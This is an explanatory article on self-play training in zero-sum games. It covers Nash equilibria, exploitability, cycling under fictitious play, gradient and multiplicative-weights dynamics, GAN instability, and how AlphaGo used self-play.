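# Self-play training in zero-sum games: cycling, instability and what AlphaGo does and does not show

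## Self-play, zero-sum games and what it means to converge

Self-play trains an AI system against itself. The opponent may be a copy of the current system, an earlier version of it, or a second system that learns at the same time and is rewarded for the opposite outcome. Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more. It is appealing because the program never runs out of opponents, and the opponents improve as it does. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traces its use through Go, chess, poker and video games. More recently, several groups have used it to make language models harder to attack.

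AlphaGo and its successors reached superhuman strength at Go with the help of self-play. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other before a human judge, and cited that record in the hope that advances in self-play would carry over to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) noted that debate produces an aligned model only if training converges to a point where both debaters try to help the user. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI set up a similar contest, training an attacking model against defending ones with computing power on the scale of some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

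### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

A policy is the rule a player uses to choose its moves. In a Go program, it is usually a neural network that takes in a board and outputs a probability for each move. In a language model, it is the network that produces the text. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other player's loss.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to illustrate the remaining ideas. The table gives the payoff to the player who picks the row. The player who picks the column receives the same number with the sign reversed.

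| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

"Always Rock" is a policy. A mixed strategy is a policy that gives each move a probability and draws a new move every round. The uniform mixture gives each of the three moves a probability of one third. A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given fixed opponent. The best response to always Rock is always Paper, which earns 1 every round.

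The uniform mixture, which plays each move with equal probability, is the only policy in this game that nobody can beat on average. Suppose the opponent plays Rock with probability *r*, Paper with probability *p* and Scissors with probability *s*. Then Paper earns *r* − *s* per round on average, Scissors earns *p* − *r*, and Rock earns *s* − *p*. These add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive, and the move that earns it beats the opponent. All three are zero only when *r*, *p* and *s* are equal.

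A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random, because this guarantees each an expected payoff of at least 0, while any other mixture lets the opponent expect more than 0.

For two-player zero-sum games with finitely many moves, John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. Write v₁(π₁, π₂) for the first player's average payoff when the players use the policies π₁ and π₂. Then:

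max over π₁ of min over π₂ of v₁(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of v₁(π₁, π₂)

A player can guarantee itself the same average payoff whether it must reveal its mixture first or gets to see the opponent's mixture before choosing. This payoff is the value of the game, which is 0 for rock-paper-scissors. A player who uses an equilibrium policy therefore gets at least the value on average against any opponent.

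That guarantee draws safety researchers to the theory. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) set up a zero-sum game between an attacker that writes prompts and a defender that answers them, with a separate model scoring the answers. They prove that if the two reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe by that model's scoring. They acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, and the theorem guarantees nothing about a training run that stops somewhere else.

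### Exploitability

Since real training runs do stop somewhere else, researchers need a measure of how far off they are. Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can win from a policy beyond the game's equilibrium value. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) defines it for a pair of policies, by a formula that optimisation theorists call the duality gap:

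exploitability(π₁, π₂) = max over π₁′ of v₁(π₁′, π₂) + max over π₂′ of v₂(π₁, π₂′)

The calculation adds the most that any first player could score against the second player's fixed policy to the most that any second player could score against the first player's fixed policy. The value of the game cancels out of this sum because one player's value is the negative of the other's. The sum is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium.

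The exploitability of a single policy in rock-paper-scissors is the sum of what a best response earns against it in each seat. Against always Rock, the best response earns 1 in either seat, so the exploitability is 1 + 1 = 2, the highest possible. Against the uniform mixture, every response earns 0, so the exploitability is 0. A player who chooses Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each loses an average of 1/4 point per round to always Paper, the best response, so the exploitability is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

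Some papers add the two terms and others average them. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) and *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use the name only for the average, which gives always playing Rock a score of 1. Zero means the same thing under both conventions, but other figures from two papers can be compared only after checking which convention each paper uses.

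### Four meanings of "converged"

A claim that a self-play run converged can mean any of four things:

1. The system's rating has stopped rising.
2. The average iterate, meaning the average of all the policies the learner held during training, is approaching a Nash equilibrium.
3. The last iterate, meaning the policy the learner holds at the end of training, is approaching a Nash equilibrium.
4. No newly trained opponent can beat the final policy.

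The rating is usually an Elo rating, a single number per player, estimated from match results and used to predict who will beat whom. One number per player makes sense if skill is transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) points out that the three moves in rock-paper-scissors, which is purely cyclic, have no meaningful levels of skill, and that most real games mix a transitive part with a cyclic one. Elo ratings still settle in such games, but *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that the values they settle on depend on how often each player meets each of the others, so a plateau in a player's rating reflects the particular pool of opponents as well as the player.

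The last iterate can be as exploitable as the game allows even when the average iterate is not exploitable at all. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with always Rock and at every step switches to the best response to its own previous policy will move to Paper, then Scissors, then Rock again. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) shows that if a sequence of this kind stops changing, it has reached a Nash equilibrium, but this one cycles forever. Each policy in the cycle has an exploitability of 2, while the average over each full cycle is the uniform mixture, which has an exploitability of 0.

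A developer can use the average policy by storing every version and drawing one at random before each game, or by training a separate network to imitate the learner's past play. The final version is more readily available when training ends, but Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calls it a methodological error to report that version instead of the average when the dynamics circle around a mixed equilibrium.

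The same learner shows why a win rate against past policies is not enough to judge convergence. The learner wins every game against its immediate predecessor, so a rating built from those matches would rise indefinitely, even though the fourth policy is identical to the first. Against its whole past, after a few full cycles, it wins a third of its games, loses a third and draws a third, which gives a flat curve. A learner that had found the uniform mixture would produce the same curve.

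The win rate can keep rising when the learner is making no real progress, and it can level off whether the learner has reached equilibrium or is still circling. Playing the newest policy against all past policies amounts to playing it against their average, but results against one opponent cannot show that the average policy is safe from all the others. A learner that always plays Rock would draw every game against its past, yet its average policy, which is also always Rock, would lose every round to always Paper. The newest policy's average score also hides the one opponent that beats it every time, and the learner's past may not contain that opponent at all. Matches against the current opponent are no better. Garrido-Merchán observes that when two learners rotate together, the win rate between them stays level while both become more exploitable.

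*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, states that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, those like Go in which players take turns and see everything. It adds that self-play may oscillate in other games. Garrido-Merchán makes the narrower claim that self-play combined with search and a neural network attains the minimax value in the tabular limit, where the program keeps a separate entry for every position, and that the support beyond that limit is experimental. The narrower claim seems safer, since no program will keep a table for a game the size of Go.

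The remaining test is to play the policy against a fresh opponent. Exact exploitability is impractical to compute in large games, because finding a true best response means working through the whole tree of possible play, and Timbers and colleagues put Go at roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points. They instead freeze the policy under test and train a new one against it, which reduces the problem to ordinary single-player reinforcement learning. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, two games small enough to compute the exact answer, their trained opponents won between 86 and nearly 100 percent of what a perfect opponent would have won.

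The result is a lower bound, so failure to find a weakness is weak evidence that none exists. When Timbers and colleagues applied the method to a chess program they had trained with the AlphaZero recipe, the new opponent beat an early version but made no progress against later ones. They suspected that it had never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

They also point out a defect in exploitability as a measure. A strong chess program that loses to a single brilliant line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. It is therefore worth reporting both whether the fresh opponent wins and how much training it needs before it starts to win.

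### How competitive training goes wrong

A learner that moves from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock is cycling. This requires a strategic cycle in the game, a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycling is hard to detect from the training run alone because every update improves the learner's play against its current opponent.

Mode collapse is the narrowing of a policy's output to a few repeated patterns. We can expect it when the opponent is fixed, because a player's average payoff is linear in its own probabilities. Some single move then always does at least as well as any mixture, so the player has no incentive to vary its moves. Liu and colleagues saw this when they trained an attacker against a fixed language model. Its attacks were varied at first but narrowed to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when it started from quite different requests.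 When attacker and defender learned together, the attacks were 17.8 percent more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning. Mode collapse in the attacker can also weaken any defender trained on its output, because the defender gets no practice against other kinds of attack.

Blind spots are weaknesses in situations that the players never create for each other. An equilibrium policy has to hold up against every opponent, but self-play supplies only the opponents the system produces, and if both players avoid a kind of position, neither gets practice in it. Timbers and colleagues found a blind spot in Go. The copy of AlphaZero they trained won every game against two established Go programs, using its network without search. A new opponent trained against the copy learned to beat it reliably, and giving the copy more time to search only delayed the opponent's discovery of how to win. The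 opponent played on without passing until the board was almost full, and then both sides passed. The copy gave itself a high chance of winning until the end, but lost when the score was counted.

Their best guess was that it had encountered such positions only at the very start of its training and had since forgotten what they led to. They acknowledge a flaw in the example. Human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded the game to the copy, whereas the scoring rule common in computer Go counts them. The example is therefore weak evidence that the program was bad at Go as people play it. But the copy had trained under the computer rule, and under that rule it was confidently wrong about positions that had almost stopped appearing in its own games.

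## Rock-paper-scissors: why simple learners go in circles

The learner that jumps from always Rock to always Paper replaces its whole policy at every step. Learning by small adjustments, as neural networks do, also leads to cycling, and a game even simpler than rock-paper-scissors shows why.

### Gradient steps spiral outward

One player picks a number *x* to make the product *xy* small, and the other picks *y* to make it large. The equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0, because when either number is zero the other player cannot change the outcome. The game closely resembles matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin and one of them wins if the faces match. If they show heads with probabilities *p* and *q*, the matcher earns 4(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½) on average, which is again a product of two distances from equilibrium.

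Suppose both players follow the gradient, so that each nudges its own number in the direction that improves its result, and suppose they move at the same moment. With a step size of η, the update is

x_new = x − ηy  and  y_new = y + ηx

and the squared distance from equilibrium becomes

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

because the terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η². With η = 0.1 and a start at distance 1, the squared distance after 100 steps is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.70, which puts the players at a distance of 1.64. Each step also turns them through about 5.7 degrees, so they circle the equilibrium once in about 63 steps.

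The gradient step points at right angles to the line that joins the players to the equilibrium, so it follows the tangent of a circle around the equilibrium and lands outside that circle. Smaller steps overshoot less. At η = 0.1, one lap adds 37 percent to the players' distance from the equilibrium. At η = 0.01, a lap takes ten times as many steps and adds 3 percent. Even in the limit of infinitely small steps, the players travel round a perfect circle, so no step size brings them closer to the equilibrium.

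Taking turns helps a little. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove that if the second player reacts to the first player's new number instead of the old one, the pair stays within bounds but never reaches the equilibrium. The average of all the positions does converge to it, and its distance from equilibrium after *t* steps shrinks in proportion to 1/(ηt). With simultaneous steps, even the average doesn't converge, because the spiral grows faster than averaging can cancel it. In the example with η = 0.1, the average for simultaneous steps is 0.26 from equilibrium after 100 steps, 1.4 after 1,000 and more than 100 after 2,000.

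So averaging works only if play stays within bounds. Probabilities always stay between 0 and 1, so results are better for games with finitely many moves. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves that when players take turns updating, the exploitability of their average play after T steps falls in proportion to 1/T. This holds if the game has an interior equilibrium, in which both players use every move with positive probability, such as the uniform mixture in rock-paper-scissors.

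### Fictitious play in the first dozen rounds

In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player counts all the moves its opponent has made so far and plays the best response to those frequencies. The earlier payoff formulas still apply, but *r*, *p* and *s* are now the number of times the opponent has played Rock, Paper and Scissors: *s* − *p* for Rock, *r* − *s* for Paper and *p* − *r* for Scissors. The player picks the move with the highest total.

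The table shows two such players who start with no history and break ties in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors. They have the same information and follow the same rule, so they always make the same choice and every round is a draw. The last column gives the exploitability of the average policy so far.

| Round | Move | Rock, Paper, Scissors so far | Totals for Rock, Paper, Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
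|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 | 0.80 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, 2 | 0.67 |
| 7 | Scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0, −2, 2 | 0.57 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 1, −3, 2 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 | 0.44 |
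| 10 | Rock | 2, 3, 5 | 2, −3, 1 | 0.40 |
| 11 | Rock | 3, 3, 5 | 2, −2, 0 | 0.36 |
| 12 | Rock | 4, 3, 5 | 2, −1, −1 | 0.33 |

The runs last 1, 3 and 5 rounds. The run of Rock that starts in round 10 lasts 7, and the next run, of Paper, lasts 9. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact counts after 9*k*² rounds: 3*k*² − 2*k* for Rock, 3*k*² for Paper and 3*k*² + 2*k* for Scissors. After 900 rounds the counts are 280, 300 and 320, and the average policy has an exploitability of 0.044. After 90,000 rounds the exploitability is 0.0044, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many rounds.

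The current policy never improves. It is always a single move, with an exploitability of 2, and it changes less and less often. After round 90,000 the players choose Rock 601 times in a row. A developer who checked halfway through that run would see a policy that had not changed for 300 rounds and could easily think training had finished.

### How fast the average settles

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages under fictitious play approach the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. When a game has many equilibria, the theorem does not guarantee that the averages settle on one of them. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives games in which the averages keep moving along the set forever, however the players break ties. This cannot happen in rock-paper-scissors, because it has only one equilibrium.

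Robinson's argument guarantees only very slow convergence. In a game with *m* moves for one player and *n* for the other, it bounds the exploitability of the average after *t* rounds by a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten moves each, the exponent is −1/18, so reducing the bound tenfold takes 10¹⁸ times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate in every game is t^(−1/2), the rate in the table above.

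Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found the first counterexample, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). In their game both players pick one of *n* options, and one player scores a point if the picks match. The exploitability falls only as t^(−1/n). But the game produces many ties, and the construction depends on an adversary settling each one in whichever way delays convergence most. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono showed in 2021 that a fixed rule for ties restores Karlin's rate in the same game. Daskalakis and Pan's simulations of games with random payoffs also agreed with the conjecture, so for a decade it seemed to hold when no adversary settled the ties.

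Wang then disproved this weaker version with a game of ten moves in which no ties occur after the first round. Additional payoffs link three copies of rock-paper-scissors within the game. Play stays in one copy for a long time before moving to the next, and the links cancel the progress made in the copy it just left, as though fictitious play had restarted. Exploitability falls as t^(−1/3).

In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that there is no slowest polynomial rate. For every whole number *k* from 2 upward, they construct a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 moves in which the rate is t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. They start from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly add groups of "reset" moves, which restore the relative scores of the older moves so that the slow trajectory can run again. A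 game with 76 moves gives a rate of t^(−1/8), at which a tenfold improvement takes a hundred million times as many rounds. They checked the main construction in the proof assistant Lean.

We don't yet know how slowly the average can converge in the worst game of a given size under a fixed tie-breaking rule, or which games keep Karlin's rate. The slow examples are purpose-built games that use the same ring of three moves that makes rock-paper-scissors cycle, and nothing suggests that a typical game converges so slowly. But the guarantee that the average converges now comes with no useful general bound on how long that takes.

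### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm for repeated decisions, keeps a probability for every move, whereas fictitious play picks a single move each round. After each round, the player multiplies each move's probability by e raised to the power η times what that move would have scored, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose both players start with half Rock, a quarter Paper and a quarter Scissors. Against that mix, Paper scores ¼ per round on average, Rock 0 and Scissors −¼. With η = 1, one update takes each player to 49.2 percent Rock, 31.6 percent Paper and 19.2 percent Scissors.

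As the steps shrink toward zero, the updates merge into a smooth motion that biologists call the replicator dynamics. Each probability grows at a percentage rate equal to its move's expected payoff minus the player's average payoff. When both players hold the same mixture, their average payoff is zero, so the growth rates of Rock, Paper and Scissors are *s* − *p*, *r* − *s* and *p* − *r*, where *r*, *p* and *s* are the moves' probabilities. These rates add up to zero, so the product *r* × *p* × *s* never changes. It is 1/32 at the mixture in the example and 1/27 at the equilibrium, which is the uniform mixture. Players who start at the example mixture therefore stay on the loop of mixtures whose product is 1/32 and never reach the equilibrium.

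The product determines the mixture's KL divergence from the uniform mixture. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it equals −⅓ log(27*rps*), so it stays constant when the product does. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) generalizes this by proving that in any two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, the sum of the two players' KL divergences from that equilibrium stays constant.

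Simple learners go in circles because a player who currently earns less than the value of the game moves toward the equilibrium, at a rate equal to the shortfall. Its opponent earns more than its own share by the same amount and moves away at the same rate, so their total distance from equilibrium stays constant. The players take turns being ahead, and these swings never die down. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) compares the total distance to the energy of a physical system without friction.

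Mertikopoulos and colleagues also prove that play is recurrent, meaning that from almost every starting point it returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. Their proof tracks the differences between the moves' accumulated payoffs. In the space of these differences, a set of starting points keeps the same volume as it moves, and the conserved quantity keeps it within bounds. Recurrence then follows from a theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 for the motion of planets.

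The result covers a family of algorithms, including a smooth form of gradient ascent, and the two players can use different ones. If the equilibrium leaves out some moves, the players gradually stop using them and keep cycling among the rest. Play settles only when the game has a single equilibrium in which each player always plays one fixed move.

Computers take finite steps, which turn the closed loop into an outward spiral, as they did for *xy*. In the example, one update lowers the product of the three probabilities from 0.0313 to 0.0298. The three multipliers cancel out because the payoffs in their exponents add up to zero, so only the rescaling affects the product. Rescaling divides each probability by the average multiplier, which is always above 1 away from equilibrium because the exponential curve bends upward and the payoffs in the exponents average zero. Every update therefore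 lowers the product and moves the players farther from the uniform mixture.

*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that this outward movement occurs in every zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, even if the step sizes decrease over time. The players' strategies move toward the boundary, where at least one move has almost no probability left. Cheung (2018) independently reached the same conclusion for constant step sizes in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, and remarks that some researchers had expected the algorithm to behave like its smooth version.

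These proofs assume that players see each other's exact probabilities. In practice, a player sees only the move its opponent drew. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that this randomness does not stop the drift, and that some player is still almost always close to abandoning one of its moves. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) proves a theorem about drift to extremes for almost all zero-sum games, but its conditions exclude classical rock-paper-scissors.

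The path can also be unpredictable. In *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, Cheung and Piliouras (2019) prove that multiplicative weights with a constant step size η is chaotic in zero-sum games, including matching pennies. A tiny difference between two starting points, measured in accumulated payoffs, doubles in on the order of 1/η² rounds, which is on the order of a hundred rounds when η = 0.1. Two runs that begin almost identically will soon hold quite different policies, even though the averages of both lie close to the equilibrium. The last policy a developer keeps therefore depends on when the run happened to stop.

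### Regret, and why it ignores the last policy

The averages behave well because algorithms such as multiplicative weights have low regret. A player's regret is what the best single policy in hindsight would have earned per round, minus what the player actually earned per round. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret shrinks to zero or below against any opponent.

Low regret leads to equilibrium in three lines of algebra. Write π̄₁ and π̄₂ for the two players' average policies and *c* for the average payoff that player 1 actually collected. A fixed policy earns the same against a sequence of opponents as it earns against their average, so the regrets are

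R₁ = max over π₁′ of v₁(π₁′, π̄₂) − c

R₂ = max over π₂′ of v₂(π̄₁, π₂′) + c

with a plus sign for player 2, who collected −*c*. When we add them, *c* disappears, and what remains is the formula for exploitability:

R₁ + R₂ = exploitability(π̄₁, π̄₂)

If both players' regrets shrink to zero, so does the exploitability of their average strategies. According to Mertikopoulos and colleagues, each player's regret falls as 1/t in the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. In the ordinary discrete-time version, with suitably decreasing steps, regret is guaranteed to fall at least as fast as 1/√t.

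Regret is a sum over rounds, so it doesn't depend on their order or on which policy came last. If two players cycle through Rock, Paper and Scissors in step, they draw every round. After each full cycle, any fixed move would also have earned them zero, so their regret is zero. Two players who always play the uniform mixture have zero regret too, which means regret can't be used to distinguish players at the equilibrium from players who keep cycling.

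Paes Leme, Piliouras and Schneider (2024), in *Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play*, use the same pattern of matching moves to show how lenient a standard low ordinary regret is. A player in that cycle could win every round by playing Paper whenever it was about to play Rock, Scissors in place of Paper, and Rock in place of Scissors. Ordinary regret does not count this missed opportunity, because it compares the player only with fixed policies, but swap regret does. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that in almost all symmetric zero-sum games, if both players start alike and use the same algorithm with low swap regret, play is close to equilibrium in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The guarantee fails if the players start differently, and two separately trained networks will rarely start alike.

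The algebra also depends on the game being zero-sum, since otherwise the collected payoffs do not cancel. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that the averages in fictitious play can then fail to converge. In his variant of rock-paper-scissors, both players get nothing when their choices match, and otherwise one gets 2 and the other 1. The player getting 1 can switch to get 2, which leaves the other player with 1, so play cycles through all six unequal outcomes. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each run is only two rounds longer than the one before and becomes a negligible part of the history. In Shapley's game, the runs grow by a roughly constant factor, so the latest run always makes up a substantial share of the history and the averages keep swinging. The guarantee for averages therefore may not hold when a training scheme adds other rewards to a zero-sum contest, such as a bonus to both players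 for fluent text.

### Policy gradient leaves the equilibrium

Most neural self-play uses some form of policy gradient, which raises the probability of moves that led to more reward than usual and lowers the probability of the others. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, in rock-paper-scissors. They used no neural network, so any failure would come from the learning rule alone. They ran it with ten random seeds from two starting points, one where both players chose moves uniformly at random and one where both always played Rock.

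They also tried two sizes of entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over many moves. The smaller, 0.0003, is typical of training a single program with no opponent, and the larger, 0.2, is typical of training with several players. Rock-paper-scissors is the most favourable setting for such a bonus, because its equilibrium is the policy that maximises entropy.

REINFORCE left the equilibrium even when it started there, and the large entropy bonus only slowed the departure. At the uniform mixture every move earns the same on average, so the initial push presumably comes from chance in the sampled moves, after which the outward drift can take over. When the players started at always Rock with the small bonus, they stayed there, since a player that never tries Paper never finds out that it wins. The test covers only one simple method and two bonus settings, and a smaller step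 size might have behaved better. But it does show that a large entropy bonus is not always enough to keep the players at the equilibrium.

The bonus also has a drawback. Holeček and Lisý ran REINFORCE with the large bonus in a three-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game. The equilibrium of this version needs no randomness, but the learner kept spreading its probability over all the moves and could not settle on the right ones. A method that pulls the learner toward a reference policy, and updates that policy from time to time, reached the equilibrium. Holeček and Lisý's overview of earlier work describes the same failure to converge across the field. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games*, likewise describe most classical algorithms in self-play as non-convergent or even chaotic.

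### Averaging neural networks

The first large neural systems to show this rotation were generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). One network, the generator, produces images, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. In the original version, this game is zero-sum. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) calls failure to converge the largest problem facing GANs and describes players that repeatedly undo each other's progress. In one experiment it reproduces, the generator had to learn a distribution with several separate clusters. It produced only one cluster at a time, a failure called mode collapse, and cycled to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject the current one.

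The theory suggests using the average of the learner's policies over training. This takes one line of code when each policy is a table of three probabilities, but it is much harder when each policy is a neural network. The theorems average what the policies do, while a developer has the networks' weights, and averaging the weights can produce a different policy. Suppose a policy has a single weight and plays Rock when the weight is near 0, Paper when it is near 1 and Scissors when it is near 2. If a learner spends half its time at 0 and half at 2, its average policy plays Rock and Scissors equally often. But its average weight is 1, which gives a policy that always plays Paper, a move the learner never played.

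The same gap affects the convergence proof for GANs. According to the tutorial, simultaneous gradient steps converge if the players can adjust their outputs directly, but the proof no longer applies when they adjust the weights of a network that produces those outputs. The tutorial also says that nobody has a theoretical argument that GANs should fail to converge.

Averaging weights can still help in practice. Gidel and colleagues applied it to GANs, along with a method that looks one step ahead before each update, and report scores 4 to 6 percent better than an earlier system on a standard set of small images. Averaging is more likely to work when the versions are close together, as recent ones usually are, because small changes to a network's weights change its output almost proportionally. It is less likely to work in a strategic cycle, where it is most needed, because the cycle takes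 the learner through policies that are far apart.

Averaging behaviour instead of weights requires keeping the old networks. *Fictitious GAN* (2018) imitates fictitious play by training each network against a stored collection of its opponent's earlier versions. The collection grows with training, and each update is still only an approximate best response, whereas Robinson's theorem assumes exact ones. With a large language model, each saved version takes up as much storage as the final model.

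In games with many moves, a program that draws an old version at random must use that version for the whole game. Blending the versions' probabilities separately at each position gives a different policy, because it includes versions that would never have reached that position and may have learned nothing about it. Training a network to imitate past play removes the need to store old versions, but the network has to learn from the positions each version actually reached, and its errors add to the exploitability.

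Developers who need a single strong network at the end of training have therefore mostly either used population training instead, which keeps old opponents in the training games, or changed the learning rule so that the current policy itself converges.

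## AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: self-play that kept improving

Programs learned board games by self-play long before AlphaGo. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, one of the earliest, improved by playing against itself, and Samuel observed cycles in the weights it gave to features of a position. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon from its own games, had reached master level by 1994. It used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimate of who will win from one position toward the estimate at the next. Learning by self-play is easier in backgammon because the dice lead to varied positions even if the program always plays the same move in the same situation.

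Go is a game without dice in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture groups by surrounding them, and compare how much of the board each holds at the end. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, so no program can search every possible game. NeuroGo and RLGO, two earlier Go programs that learned by self-play, reached only a weak amateur level.

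### AlphaGo: one day of self-play on top of human games

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained AlphaGo in stages. In the first stage, which used no self-play, DeepMind trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from strong amateurs' online games, until it predicted the human's move 57 percent of the time.

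A copy of this network then learned by self-play. It played 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, in one day on 50 graphics processors. The learning rule was REINFORCE, the policy gradient method that left the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors:

change in weights ∝ z × gradient of log p(move | position)

Here z is +1 if the learner won the game and −1 if it lost. A win makes all of the learner's moves in that game more likely, and a loss makes them all less likely, even the good ones.

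In each batch, the learner played an earlier version of itself, drawn at random from a pool. The current version joined the pool every 500 batches, so the pool held about 20 versions by the end. Silver and colleagues write that drawing opponents this way "stabilizes training by preventing overfitting to the current policy". The method resembles fictitious play, but each update is a small gradient step instead of a best response. They report no run without the pool, so we can't tell how much it helped. The resulting network beat the one trained on human games in more than 80 percent of games. Without search, it won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program.

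The next stage trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. The first attempt used complete human games and overfitted. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised results, with a squared error of 0.19 on its training data and 0.37 on new games. The team then generated 30 million games and took one position from each. In each game, the human-trained network played the opening moves, one random move followed for variety, and the self-play network finished the game for both sides. Training on these positions gave an error of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new games.

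During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks through Monte Carlo tree search, which built a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations. Each simulation started from the current position and moved down the tree, at every step picking the move with the highest sum of its average result in earlier simulations and a bonus. The bonus favoured moves to which the policy network gave high probability, and shrank as a move was visited more often. When the simulation reached the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluated the position there, giving equal weight to the value network and to a rollout, a quick game played to the end between simple policies. It then used the evaluation to update the averages along the path. After all the simulations, it played the most visited move.

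Single-machine AlphaGo played better with both rollouts and the value network than with either alone. Its Elo rating was 2,890 with both, 2,416 with rollouts alone, 2,177 with the value network alone and 1,517 with no search.

AlphaGo guided its search with the human-trained network, which worked better in this role than the self-play network, even though the self-play network beat it in four games out of five. Silver and colleagues presume that humans choose a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. If they are right, one day of self-play had already narrowed the policy enough to make it a worse guide for the search. Self-play contributed to the finished program through the value network.

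AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games, although Fan won two of five informal games played with shorter time limits. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

Lee won the fourth game, which turned on his move 78, a wedge in the middle of the board to which AlphaGo had given a probability of about one in 10,000. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said on Twitter that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. The value network put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70 percent at that point, and the estimate collapsed only around move 87. For those eight moves, AlphaGo overestimated its chances in a position that a human had steered it into. This looks like a blind spot that AlphaGo's games against other programs had not revealed.

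### AlphaGo Zero: training toward the search

AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started from a network with random weights. The network output a probability for each move, **p**, and a value, *v*, for the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. They dropped the rollouts and moved the tree search inside the training loop.

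For every move of every training game, the program ran 1,600 simulations. The bonus for a move in the search was

U = c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

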